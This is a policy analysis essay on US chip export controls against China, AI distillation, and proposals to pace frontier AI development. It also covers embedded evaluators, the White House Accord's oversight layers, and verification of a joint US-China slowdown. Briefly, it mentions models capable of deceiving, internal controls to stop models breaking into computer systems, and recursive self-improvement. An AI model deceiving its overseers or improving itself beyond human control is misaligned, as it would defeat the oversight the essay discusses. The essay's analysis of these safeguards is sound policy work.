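The delay of Z.ai's GLM-5.5 suggests that some developers depend heavily on distillation. A person familiar with the matter told The Business Times that increasingly effective safeguards against distillation were partly responsible. In the meantime, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which builds on an existing 750-billion-parameter model. The company said a new design let GLM-5.4 match models about three times its size or larger. Z.ai can therefore make progress without distillation, but apparently not as fast as it had planned.

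Chip controls cannot replace these safeguards, but they can make them more effective. A developer needs compute to train on the answers it has collected, so one with little compute can do less with them. Distillation also makes the follower's progress depend on the leader's. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) points out that Chinese companies would have less capable models to distil if American progress slowed down.

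### A turn towards open models

The controls may have changed what Chinese developers work on as well as how fast they work. Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, looked at what developers did around four American policy events: the CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022, which subsidised American chipmaking, and the export rules of October 2022, October 2023 and December 2024.

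Jin and colleagues used data from GitHub, a website where programmers share code. Programmers can make a personal copy of a project, called a fork, to use or change it. The researchers counted the weekly forks of projects related to large language models (AI models that work with text) during the five weeks around each event. They compared activity in China with activity in the United States, and language-model projects with other software.

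Weekly forks rose by 0.143 per project in China, or one additional copy a week for every seven projects, and by 0.012 in the United States. The Chinese increase was largest around the export rules that directly limited access to advanced chips. After October 2022, Chinese researchers' output of papers on saving compute also rose relative to that of American researchers. These included papers on compressing models or running them on small devices.

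The GitHub result is weaker than it looks. The data do not show where programmers live, so Jin and colleagues inferred it from the time of day, assigning activity up to hour 17 to China and later activity to the United States. If the times are in Coordinated Universal Time, as GitHub's normally are, the "Chinese" part of the day also includes the European working day and the American morning. DeepSeek's release of its V3 model less than four weeks after the December 2024 rule could also have affected the counts, because many programmers would have copied language-model software that month anyway.

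Jin and colleagues present their findings as an association, and Chinese government support for open collaboration goes back at least to 2015, so the controls probably strengthened an existing trend rather than starting one. The study does not measure whether the controls slowed the development of China's best models. It is more useful as evidence that they may have hurt the United States. Chinese and American researchers mention Chinese open models in their papers at similar rates, so these models have already spread into American research. American patents rarely mention them, perhaps because companies prefer not to advertise their use. If the controls made China's open models more attractive, the controls weakened the American position in global distribution while protecting the American lead in capability.

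### Better algorithms or more chips?

The case for chip controls assumes that the best models need enormous amounts of compute. That assumption looked less certain after 4 December 2026, when Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress had been the main source of capability growth in recent years. He also wrote that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, had used fewer than 10^26 operations. Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, said the same day that many had used far fewer, according to 自由時報's *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法* (2026).

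In May, when Anthropic argued for tighter controls, it had written that most gains in AI had historically come from using more compute. Both statements can be true, because the first covers recent years and the second covers more than a decade. But if algorithms now matter more than compute, a policy that restricts only chips might leave the larger source of progress unrestricted.

Kaplan's figures weaken one version of the argument. The chips in the Supermicro case could complete a training run of 10^26 operations in less than three months, so China has enough chips to train a model like many of the Claude models of 2026. It lacks Anthropic's methods, but it may get them through leaks or discover them independently.

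The limit on remote access will also become less strict in practice if it stays at 760 H100s. If methods keep improving sixfold a year, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today will take only about 3 × 10^24 in two years, which 760 H100s could perform in less than four months. A fixed limit can therefore only delay China's access to a given capability.

But a final training run uses only a small part of a developer's compute. At a recent rental price of $7.19 per hour for an Nvidia B300 chip, a run of 10^26 operations would cost roughly $220 million. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, an analysis for Epoch AI, Josh You estimates that compute and related infrastructure cost Anthropic almost $10 billion between July and September 2026, so one such run would account for about 2% of that spending. Much of the rest serves customers, but researchers also need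 compute to test ideas, most of which fail. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model of this search for better methods, which he takes from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45.

Labour includes the work of both people and AI. If two countries have equal research labour and one has r times as much research compute as the other, its methods improve r^0.45 times as fast. The other country would need r^(0.45/0.55) times as much labour to keep up.

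| US advantage in research compute | US progress compared with China's | Labour China would need to keep up |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 1.6 times as fast | 2.5 times as much |
| 11 times | 2.9 times as fast | 7 times as much |
| 25 times | 4.3 times as fast | 14 times as much |

On this model, compute limits algorithmic progress too. The table may understate the American advantage, because AI systems that do research run on chips, so a country with less compute also has less AI labour. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, describes another effect that favours the country with more chips. Many improved methods help much more in large training runs than in small ones. A Chinese developer that copied such a method but trained at a smaller scale would gain less from it.

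But the model predicts that the American lead would grow faster than anyone had observed by 2025. With an 11-fold compute advantage and no exchange of ideas, the lead would grow by about eight months every year, whereas Epoch's estimates of the lead stayed between 4 and 14 months for three years. American methods must have reached China, or Chinese developers must have had much more compute than the 11-fold gap implies. The evidence on distillation, smuggling and renting suggests that both happened.

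Chip controls are better at slowing China's search for new methods than at keeping existing ones from it. Algorithmic progress makes the controls depend more on secrecy. If a company publishes a method that makes training six times as efficient, or lets someone steal it, China gains about as much as it would from having six times as many chips for training.

### The case for selling chips

Huang wants to sell to China because he thinks that American technological leadership comes from the whole world using American products. Chinese programmers who work with Nvidia's chips write software for them, which makes it harder to switch to Huawei. Chinese purchases also help pay for Nvidia's research and leave Huawei with fewer customers and less practice. Huang also considers the controls futile, because China can use its other advantages, such as abundant energy, to combine many weaker chips.

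The Internet Governance Project largely agrees, while noting that this is also in Nvidia's interest. It argues that putting AI to work across the economy matters more than building the best model first. It also cites Federal Reserve economists who studied export controls since 2010. They estimated that American suppliers lost $158 billion in market value and the Chinese targets lost $18 billion. The affected American companies' revenue fell by 8.9% on average and their workforce by 7.3%.

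These losses are real, but they cover many industries and are weak evidence about AI research. Sales to China add to research budgets only if Nvidia could not have sold the same chips to someone else. McGuire says in the CFR podcast that every American AI company is short of compute and that chip production is stretched very thin. Under these conditions, most chips sold to China are chips that American or allied customers do not get. Huang's argument about revenue would be stronger if demand fell.

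Selling American chips to China can make it dependent on them only if its government allows it, and Beijing has discouraged its laboratories from buying the H200. The executive whom Anthropic quotes dismissed the idea that importing American chips would slow China's efforts to become self-sufficient. He wants the chips, so his opinion is weak evidence by itself, but it is consistent with the government's actions.

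Allen compares the case for selling with a proposal to sell China nuclear submarines. The revenue would help American shipyards, and China could buy submarines better than its own. But China would copy them as fast as it could and keep supporting its own shipyards, because it would never trust the United States to go on selling.

The comparison works well for chipmaking machines, which Allen was mainly discussing, but is less convincing for finished chips. Huawei's engineers can take an Nvidia chip apart, but that would not give SMIC the machines to make a copy. China therefore learns much less from buying chips than from buying the equipment that makes them, so one can favour selling it chips while opposing equipment sales.

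Timing is the more serious problem with selling chips. McGuire thinks the planned H200 sales could give China about as much computing power as it can produce in a year, depending on the size of the orders. For the sales to leave China with less compute overall, they would later have to reduce its own production by more than that amount. Even then, China would have the extra compute during the years when AI begins to speed up AI research, and the loss would come afterwards. Huang's policy is therefore much less attractive to someone who thinks the next few years will decide the outcome than to someone who expects a slow competition over several decades.

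### Do the controls speed up Chinese investment?

China was trying to build its own chip industry years before the 2022 controls, through its Made in China 2025 plan and a national chip investment fund. But American restrictions made the effort more urgent. In April 2018 Washington cut off ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecommunications equipment, from American suppliers. Afterwards, Beijing told local governments to "do everything in their power" to promote chipmaking. In 2019 the memory maker YMTC began a campaign to replace American suppliers, with more than 800 people working on it full-time. Allen points out that no significant American control applied to YMTC at the time, so the fear of future controls was enough to prompt the campaign.

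More investment does not always produce faster progress. Allen cites a 2024 analysis by the investment research firm Bernstein that compared China's progress in different parts of the chip industry with its official targets. It found that China was likely to beat its targets for designing and manufacturing chips but might miss those for the machines and materials used to make them. The difficulty of each technology predicted progress better than the strictness of American controls did.

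China has also advanced quickly in industries without export controls. It dominates the production of solar cells and of the machines that make them. Tesla's factory in Shanghai gets more than 95% of its parts locally, and the suppliers it helped develop now also serve its Chinese competitors. Before October 2022, foreign companies gave similar help to Chinese chip factories by installing machines, training staff and sometimes doing contract research on advanced production methods. The controls took that help away from the most advanced factories while giving Chinese suppliers more customers.

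For the most advanced chips, the controls have probably hurt China more than they have helped it so far, because SMIC has had money and political support but, without foreign machines and expertise, still cannot replace TSMC. The controls may well have helped Chinese manufacturers of simpler chipmaking machines. Lifting them now would not undo that, because Chinese leaders would expect a later president to bring them back. Allen thinks no American policy could persuade China to stop replacing American chipmaking technology, and recommends making that replacement as expensive and complicated as possible.

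## Slowing down at home while keeping chips from China

If export controls hold back Chinese AI developers, American developers can slow down for a while and still be ahead. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei proposed that American companies pace themselves, which means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities, without halting it, so that safety work can keep up. The US government would keep chips from China to preserve as much of the American lead as possible during the slowdown.

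### Why Amodei changed his mind

In January 2026 Amodei thought a slowdown was impossible. *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l'IA (texte intégral)* (Puel, 2026) reports that he already thought AI threatened humanity's existence, but argued that autocracies would carry on without restraint if democracies slowed down. In June he wrote that measures such as transparency laws and chip controls were not enough, but that they "have felt like all that was possible".

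Two developments over the summer persuaded Amodei to go further: faster progress as AI took over more AI research, and the incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face. He had also come to think that researchers could now make good use of extra time. Amodei writes that a pause made little sense in 2023 because models then were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world. Slowing down to study their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models can teach researchers a great deal about what goes wrong, and he believes an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

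Amodei's view of China has changed much less. Just after DeepSeek became famous, an interviewer from ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology, asked how he could support export controls after warning about racing. Amodei answered that the two positions "aren't really opposed", and that he worried about the United States and China being equally matched.

In his September essay, Amodei treats autocracies' progress as a limit on how much democracies can slow down. He does not claim that autocracies would slow down if democracies did. In Bauschard's summary, democracies can slow down only by the lead that American companies hold over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party.

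### The September plan and its sequel

The September plan has three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier developer gives a team of outside specialists, such as METR's, the kind of access its own employees have. The team checks whether the company keeps its safety commitments, reports incidents, and examines training methods as well as finished models.
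2. **Coordination among democracies.** Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators immediately and asked governments to require them of its competitors. Puel calls this the first time an AI laboratory had promised such measures without waiting for others, but considers them modest. They are modest because a company can develop AI at full speed while evaluators watch, and only the two kinds of coordination would slow development.

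In the essay, Amodei also asks Washington to stop selling powerful AI chips and chipmaking machines to China and to crack down on smuggling and remote access (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). He wants action against distillation too. *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (People's Daily Online, 2026) quotes a passage in which he predicts that these measures would "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years", the period in which he thinks AI will matter most geopolitically.

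In the November sequel, Amodei turned his proposals for American companies into an outline for legislation based on five principles. Companies would have to assess their models' risks, submit to tests and audits, accept embedded evaluators, obey speed limits that prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pace the frontier of AI. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, a December 2026 analysis of American technology controls, describes full recursive self-improvement as models building their successors without human intervention. This is not yet possible but may be near.

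Unlike a voluntary arrangement, a law would also bind companies that disagree with Amodei. He still rejects a complete stop as infeasible and undesirable, and wants the United States to seek safety cooperation with China "while also holding the line on export controls". Rhodium Group argues that if full self-improvement is dangerous enough to justify American speed limits, the United States can accept them only if China slows down at the same time.

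### How long a lead would last

Suppose that the United States is nine months ahead, somewhat more than the best estimates for mid-2026. Let u be the American pace and c the Chinese pace, each as a fraction of the usual pace. As long as China is moving faster, the lead lasts

9 / (c − u) months.

If the United States has a nine-month lead and slows to two-thirds of its usual pace while China continues at full pace, China gains a third of a month each month, so the lead lasts 27 months. If chip controls also cut China's pace to five-sixths, China gains only a sixth of a month each month, and the lead lasts 54 months.

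Safety researchers gain only the time that the slowdown adds. Without controls, the United States takes 27 months to make progress that would take 18 at its usual pace, so researchers gain nine months. With controls, it takes 54 months to make 36 months of progress, so they gain 18.

| China's pace | Lead lasts if US pace is 2/3 (months) | Extra time for safety (months) | Lead lasts if US pace is 1/2 (months) | Extra time for safety (months) |
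|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 27 | 9 | 18 | 9 |
| 11/12 | 36 | 12 | 22 | 11 |
| 5/6 | 54 | 18 | 27 | 14 |
| 3/4 | 108 | 36 | 36 | 18 |

If China keeps up its full pace, researchers gain only as much extra time as the original lead, however sharply the United States slows down. This is the reason for Amodei's limit, and a nine-month lead provides less than the year or two he wants. If controls reduce China's pace to five-sixths, the extra time falls within that one-to-two-year range. A mild slowdown then gains more time in total than a sharp one, because the controls have longer to work, but it gains that time more slowly. After a year, researchers have gained six months if the United States slows to half its pace, but only four if it slows to two-thirds. If the danger is as close as Amodei fears, the sharper slowdown may still be better.

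All these figures apply only if the United States uses up its whole lead. If it kept three months in reserve, the 18 extra months would shrink to 12. Amodei is therefore too optimistic when he writes that coordinated pacing would not sacrifice the American lead. At two-thirds of its usual pace, the United States would keep its whole lead only if China's pace also fell to two-thirds, and would widen it only if China's fell further. At full American speed, cutting China's pace to five-sixths would add two months to the lead every year, which the United States could either keep or spend on safety.

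The calculation also assumes that both countries move at a steady pace, all American companies slow down equally, safety research continues at full speed, and controls take effect immediately. A steady Chinese pace is doubtful. If American companies stopped AI from doing most of their research and Chinese companies did not, China might speed up during the American slowdown.

Copying would have the opposite effect. If half of China's progress comes from copying American models and methods, that half moves at the American pace. When the United States slows to two-thirds speed, China's pace then falls to 1/2 + (1/2 × 2/3) = 5/6 without any new controls, and the lead lasts 54 months instead of 27. If only a quarter of China's progress comes from copying, its pace falls to 11/12 and the lead lasts 36 months. If half comes from copying and controls lower China's pace by another 1/6, to 2/3, China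 stops catching up. Nobody has measured the share of China's progress that comes from copying well enough to plan around it.

Rhodium Group estimates that ending smuggling and unregulated remote access and withdrawing H200 licences would increase the American compute advantage in 2027 from 6 times to 12 times. With AI methods becoming six times as efficient every year, that would lengthen the lead that compute provides from 12 months to about 17.

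That benefit may not last. Rhodium Group expects the advantage in 2030 to be 17-fold if China struggles to expand its chip production, but only 5-fold if it succeeds. The longer slowdown in the example, 54 months from December 2026, would last until mid-2031, so its later years would rely on controls that may have lost much of their effect.

### Support and opposition in the United States

Altman and Musk supported the September essay on the day it appeared. In *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026), a discussion published by the Carnegie Endowment, Scott Singer mentions a statement in which nearly 1,400 employees of frontier AI companies call for the tools needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". But his colleague Anton Leicht had heard little from other companies about the details and noted that not all of them were supportive.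 He considers this serious because almost as much risk remains if even one major developer refuses.

Companies would first have to agree on what pacing means. Leicht suggests a standard could be based on what models can do, how companies allocate their compute, or how they divide resources between serving customers and developing new systems. A limit on the size of training runs would probably miss too much, because most Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10^26 operations, according to Kaplan. A limit on research compute would cover more, but evaluators would have to distinguish research from ordinary business.

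Jensen Huang, who resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in November but soon returned to the post, opposes tighter controls. Rhodium Group reports that he also plays down recursive self-improvement as another normal step in AI development. Slower AI development could reduce demand for Nvidia's chips.

Trump rejected the proposal, calling it a conspiracy that benefits China, and European governments ruled out halting AI, according to *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China* (Hsiao, 2026). House Speaker Mike Johnson said that the United States could not have a moratorium without losing its edge over China, and that AI companies could regulate themselves (Qi, 2026, *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*). But Amodei had not proposed a moratorium, and his essay explicitly says that pacing does not mean halting technical progress. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent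 wanted AI companies to answer for what they create but stressed staying ahead of China, and Amodei cites him approvingly on the danger of a Chinese lead.

Since then, the US government has done more to address China than the pace of American AI. The November rule on remote access restricts one of the practices Amodei had complained about, and Rhodium Group calls it the biggest technology control of Trump's second term. The scandal that led to Huang's resignation contributed to the timing, so Amodei's essay may have had little to do with the rule. At home, the administration has preferred promises from the companies.

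### What the White House Accord commits companies to

The most important of these promises is the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed it on 29 September 2026, as Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. It asks companies that train and deploy frontier models to set up four layers of oversight:

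1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, including risks from hacking and from biological and chemical weapons. They should also keep models from breaking into computer systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes the problems they reveal.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
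4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from everyone involved and ensures that the company deals with the problems.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards. The commitments are not legally binding for now, though the text says it may eventually make sense to turn them into law. Trump called the Accord morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that, at the same event, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Axios summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026).

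Amodei says the Accord recommends steps similar to his embedded evaluators. Its outside auditor does resemble them, but it only has to assess a company's controls, whereas Amodei's evaluators would work inside the company and report incidents. The Accord may make American AI safer, but without penalties or a limit on speed, it doesn't control the pace of development. At the signing, Amodei said "we can win safely", as quoted in Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

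### Can the United States contain China and cooperate with it?

China's commerce ministry called the September essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI", according to Stan. Stan points out that the ministry treated a private essay as official American policy, although the White House had rejected the essay's main proposal. The foreign ministry accused Amodei of fearmongering.

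Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, criticized Amodei in an interview with the Global Times, a state newspaper. Xiang said Amodei admits that pacing AI worldwide will require China's cooperation, but also wants to restrict China's chips, computing power and models to widen the American lead.

The two aims are logically compatible. Rivals can withhold military technology from each other and still cooperate where both would suffer from an accident, as the United States and the Soviet Union did when they shared information about controlling nuclear weapons. A small recent example came in September 2026, when Xi Jinping visited the United States and the White House took steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents while American chip controls were in force.

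A hotline requires no sacrifice from China, but a joint slowdown could leave it behind for good. Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that Beijing will not accept a deal that puts it permanently in second place. Amodei's plan asks China to slow down while the United States keeps both its lead and its chip controls, and offers little in return except a lower risk of catastrophe. That could be enough if Chinese leaders feared a catastrophe as much as he does. Singer thinks China's position may change as its companies see evidence of serious danger in their own models, but that may not happen in time.

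Under the plan, Chinese developers would also have to trust an American company that wants to hold them back. In September a blog post by Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek, spread widely in China. According to *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026), Liu expects AI to take over his speciality within about a year but sees no point in slowing down, because other companies would build the same models anyway. He especially does not want Anthropic to control the most advanced AI. He is only one researcher, but his reasoning is close to Amodei's in January. Both saw no point in stopping alone, and neither trusts the other's side with the best models.

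The United States can slow down without Chinese cooperation, but only for as long as its lead and its chip controls allow. According to Qi, Amodei told CBS News that the "toughest dilemma" in his proposal was what to do if China refuses to slow down. Under his own rule, American companies would have to speed up again before China caught up, even if safety research was not ready.

### Antitrust law

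Competition law is meant to stop rival companies from agreeing to compete less. An agreement among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to improve their models more slowly could look like that, even if their aim was to prevent a disaster. Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. Leicht notes that some say the president could use antitrust provisions to stop the companies from coordinating.

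The legal risk depends on what the companies agree to do. Sharing test methods or reporting incidents to each other restricts competition much less than a common limit on research. The Accord gives the companies political cover to meet and write safety standards, but using those meetings to agree on a limit to the pace of research would carry a much larger legal risk.

Legislation would largely solve the antitrust problem, because companies that obey a legal limit on how fast they develop AI are not making a private agreement. But in September, Leicht thought Congress was unlikely to act in time. The Democrats' victory in the November midterm elections may improve the chances of a law, but Trump could veto it. Until the government changes its position, antitrust law is a good reason to doubt that companies will coordinate, but not a reason to think they would be wrong to do so.

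### Who would profit from a slowdown?

Anthropic was ahead of other American AI companies when its chief executive, Amodei, proposed slowing the race between them. Karpf believes that Amodei is sincere but points out that all his proposals would benefit Anthropic, which was preparing to sell shares to the public. He also doubts that evaluators embedded in the company would stay independent. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year, so an evaluator doing similar work alongside its staff for a fifth of the pay will eventually apply for one. Amodei compares the evaluators to bank supervisors, but Karpf replies that those supervisors can do their job only because the government requires banks to admit them.

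Chinese commentators have similar suspicions. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University told the Global Times that Amodei wants to protect Anthropic from cheaper Chinese open models. Liu Shaoshan, a robotics researcher who once worked with Amodei, said that an AI company becomes "strategic infrastructure", and therefore more valuable, once people believe that AI will decide national security.

Anthropic has an interest in controls on its Chinese competitors, but whether it would benefit from slower American development depends on the rule. If every company had to slow its research by the same proportion, Anthropic would probably stay in front. But if the rule capped how capable a model could be, Anthropic would reach the cap first and its rivals would catch up while it waited. Altman had little reason to support a slowdown if he expected it only to protect Anthropic's position, so his support is modest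 evidence against the view that this is its only purpose.

The evidence on the evaluators' independence is mixed. METR has sharply criticised Anthropic's risk report, which captured auditors don't usually do. But METR works at Anthropic by invitation, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative in its study of AI research. Karpf is right that evaluators need legal authority, and Amodei's legislative outline would provide it better than a promise from Anthropic.

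### Models that outsiders cannot see

A company can delay releasing a model while its researchers use it to build the next one. Customers and foreign governments would then see a slowdown even though AI was still speeding up AI research, which was Amodei's original concern. A useful speed limit therefore has to cover what companies do with unreleased models.

Embedded evaluators could check this because they would have access to training as well as finished models. They would also need computer records and staff who understand them, and Singer warns that the science of verifying such commitments is still young. Beijing would have even less reason to believe an American promise, because Chinese officials would be relying on American evaluators whom an American company had allowed in.

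Unreleased models also make the US lead hard to measure. If American companies had private models three months ahead of their public ones, and Chinese companies released everything immediately, a public lead of nine months would really be a lead of 12. The United States could then work at two-thirds of its usual pace for 36 months before China caught up, instead of 27. If instead Chinese companies had the private models and American companies released everything immediately, the real lead would be six months and would last only 18. If the United States planned a 27-month slowdown based on the public lead, China could overtake it without the United States noticing.

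### Would any slowdown be a gift to China?

*Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (Leavy, 2026) says that a country can win in AI by reaching superintelligence first or by providing the open-weight model on which everyone else builds. Leavy thinks Amodei's plan would take both chances away from the United States. Alibaba's Qwen has already had three billion downloads in six months. If American rules require a company to be able to withdraw a dangerous model, American developers could not legally release open-weight models, because nobody can recall them once they are released.

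His argument about open models is partly right. A strict requirement of that kind would leave the market for open models to China unless it exempted less capable ones. But most leading American developers already kept their best models closed for commercial reasons, and Chinese open models became popular without any American slowdown. The damage would depend on how capable a model had to be before the rule applied.

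Leavy is right that, in the race to superintelligence, China gains ground whenever the United States slows down and China does not. In the nine-month example, each year the United States works at two-thirds of its usual pace shrinks its lead by four months if China keeps its full pace, by two months if China slows to five-sixths of its pace, and not at all if China also slows to two-thirds. The United States would be giving up a known amount of lead for time to make AI safer, and it could end the slowdown before the lead ran out. Slowing down would be a mistake only if the extra safety were worth less than the lost months of lead.

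### What has slowed since September

American AI has slowed very little. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September after disappointing alignment tests, which delayed its next flagship model by about a month. The company was applying its own standards and had no agreement with rivals that required the delay. Anthropic says it has begun working with embedded evaluators. Congress has not limited the speed of AI development, and the companies have not announced a shared limit.

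Public test scores kept rising in the same period, and by December Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led Artificial Analysis' overall ranking. Scores could keep rising for a while after a real slowdown, because companies release models months after starting work on them. But METR's study of Anthropic gave no sign that research there was about to slow down.

Ma Jihua, a Chinese telecommunications analyst, had predicted this in September, telling the Global Times that no company would slow down and that each wanted the others to. So far, the signs of a slowdown are clearer in China. The best Chinese score in the same ranking has barely risen in recent weeks, and Z.ai missed its November target for GLM-5.5. The remote-access rule took effect only on 19 November, too late to explain much of this.

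## Offering China chips in return for a joint slowdown

If China slowed down too, American developers could take more time for safety work than their lead allows. Amodei wants to keep restricting China's access to chips while the two countries talk about safety. In October 2026, Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib suggested an alternative they call "trade throttling for pacing", in which the United States would stop holding back China's AI if China joined a slowdown that also bound American companies.

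### Why China would want something in return

Goldstein and Salib claim that China will not sign a deal that leaves it in second place for good. They conclude that the United States must be ready to threaten to throttle Chinese AI if it wants a deal that binds both countries. Their argument also requires that the United States be able to slow Chinese AI considerably, most obviously through chip controls, and that China prefer a joint slowdown to being throttled.

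Chinese officials talk as if second place were unacceptable. After Xi's visit to Washington in September, Foreign Minister Wang Yi said that fairness between the two countries meant "not seeking unilateral absolute advantage", according to Xinhua's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026). Wang was speaking about relations in general, not AI, so his remark is only modest evidence that China would find second place in AI unacceptable.

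A better reason for Beijing to object is that an equal slowdown would lengthen the American lead in time. Suppose the United States is nine months ahead and both countries slow to half their usual pace. China would then need 18 months instead of nine to reach today's American level, even though the gap in capability would stay the same.

China would probably accept a deal only if it could gain ground on the United States. The two countries could, for example, agree on a level of capability that neither may exceed until both are satisfied with the safety work. If that ceiling were set at today's American level, American companies would stop there and China would catch up in about nine months, or sooner with more chips. The United States would give up its lead in return for China's agreement not to overtake it.

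Neither government would want to make its whole concession first, so they would have to trade in stages. For example:

1. Both governments declare their large data centres and the chips in them, and inspectors check the declarations.
2. Both order their companies to stay below the ceiling.
3. Once inspectors confirm that China is complying, the United States licenses a first batch of chips.
4. More batches follow at fixed intervals for as long as both countries keep to the limit and admit inspectors.
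5. If China refuses the deal or breaks it, the United States stops deliveries and makes its controls stricter than they are today.

### When each side would agree

Made-up scores help to show when such a trade could work. A race under today's controls scores 0 for both countries.

| | China slows down | China carries on |
|---|---|---|
| United States slows down | US 5, China 1 | US −3, China 3 |
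| United States carries on | US 3, China −3 | US 0, China 0 |

The United States prefers to slow down if China does (5 points rather than 3), but to carry on if China carries on (0 rather than −3). China gets only 1 point from a joint slowdown because it stays in second place, so it carries on whatever the United States does. Both countries end up with 0, although both would do better by slowing down together.

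Now suppose Washington makes its controls depend on what China does. If both countries slow down, Washington relaxes the controls, which raises China's payoff by 2 points and lowers the United States' by 1. If China doesn't slow down, Washington tightens them, which lowers China's payoff by 2.

| | China slows down | China carries on |
|---|---|---|
| United States slows down | US 4, China 3 | US −3, China 1 |
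| United States carries on | US 3, China −3 | US 0, China −2 |

China now prefers to slow down if the United States does (3 against 1), and to carry on if the United States carries on (−2 against −3). Each country will slow down only if the other does, so a joint slowdown becomes possible, though not certain. If v is what relaxed controls are worth to China and t is what tighter ones cost it, China joins an American slowdown when

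1 + v > 3 − t, so when v + t > 2.

China's incentive to join a deal depends on how much looser the chip controls would be if it agreed than if it refused. Washington can widen that gap by offering to loosen controls, threatening to tighten them, or both. Either the offer or the threat could be enough alone if it were large. Controls that are equally strict either way may slow China down, but they give it no reason to join. Selling chips without conditions also gives it no reason to join, and leaves Washington with less to offer.

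Washington has both loosened and tightened its chip controls on China. Trump approved H200 sales in December 2025 and did not seem to have received anything from China in return, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). He had won a trade truce from Xi six weeks earlier without offering chips. The remote-access rule of November 2026 tightened the controls, but Washington did not present it as part of a trade for a slowdown.

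The United States also has to consider that China might cheat. Let p be its confidence that China will keep the deal, and let −x be its score if it slows down alone. With the scores in the second table, slowing down is better when

4p − x(1 − p) > 3p, so when p > x / (1 + x).

At x = 3, the United States needs to be more than 75% confident. If inspectors could spot a violation so early that American companies lost little by resuming, x might fall to 1, and 50% confidence would be enough. If the United States had already delivered enough chips for China to overtake it quickly, x might rise to 6, and the required confidence would rise to 86%. Generous chip sales make a deal more attractive to China but riskier for the United States, unless verification also improves.

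### What inspectors would have to establish

Inspectors could answer some questions much more easily than others.

| Question | How to answer it | State of the method |
|---|---|---|
| Where are the large data centres? | Declarations, satellite images, electricity records | Works well for large sites |
| How many AI chips does each one hold? | Sales records and counts on site | Simple in principle, but needs access that neither country has granted |
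| Has an exported chip stayed where it should be? | Software on the chip, timed signals | Feasible, but not yet in general use |
| Are the chips training a model or serving customers? | Computer logs, measurements of power and data traffic | Unproven between rivals |
| How fast is research advancing? | Evaluators with access to staff and unreleased models | Just beginning inside American companies |

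The largest data centres are easy to find. One with 100,000 H100s needs about 70 megawatts for the chips alone, and more for cooling. Once inspectors know the number and type of chips at a site, they can calculate how much training it could have done. At 40% of their full 16-bit speed, 100,000 H100s perform 10^26 operations in 29 days and about 12 × 10^26 in a year. Inspectors could rule out much larger training runs at that site without reading the company's code.

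This kind of inspection has precedents. Tech Policy Press' *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* points out that the United States and the Soviet Union worked together on satellite monitoring, on-site inspections and exchanges of data about missile systems. Counting missiles is similar to counting the chips in a building, but not to finding out what those chips are calculating.

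A chip's location is also fairly easy to check. In one proposed method, a trusted server sends the chip a coded question and measures how long the answer takes. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that answers a server in Singapore within two milliseconds must be within about 200 kilometres of it and cannot be in China.

The Chip Security Act could make such location checks mandatory, and opponents of chip sales want them too. American Compass' *Protecting American AI Dominance from China’s Globalization Playbook* recommends both mandatory location checks and a complete ban on selling advanced AI chips to Chinese entities. The US could therefore develop the technology before deciding whether to offer China a trade. But it cannot require Huawei to build the technology into its chips, so inspectors would have to count those on site.

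It is harder to tell whether a data centre is training a model or serving customers. Chips training a model exchange large amounts of data with each other for weeks, while chips serving customers mostly answer separate requests. The difference is less clear in reinforcement learning, where a model in training also produces huge numbers of answers. Logs could help if inspectors could confirm that nothing was missing.

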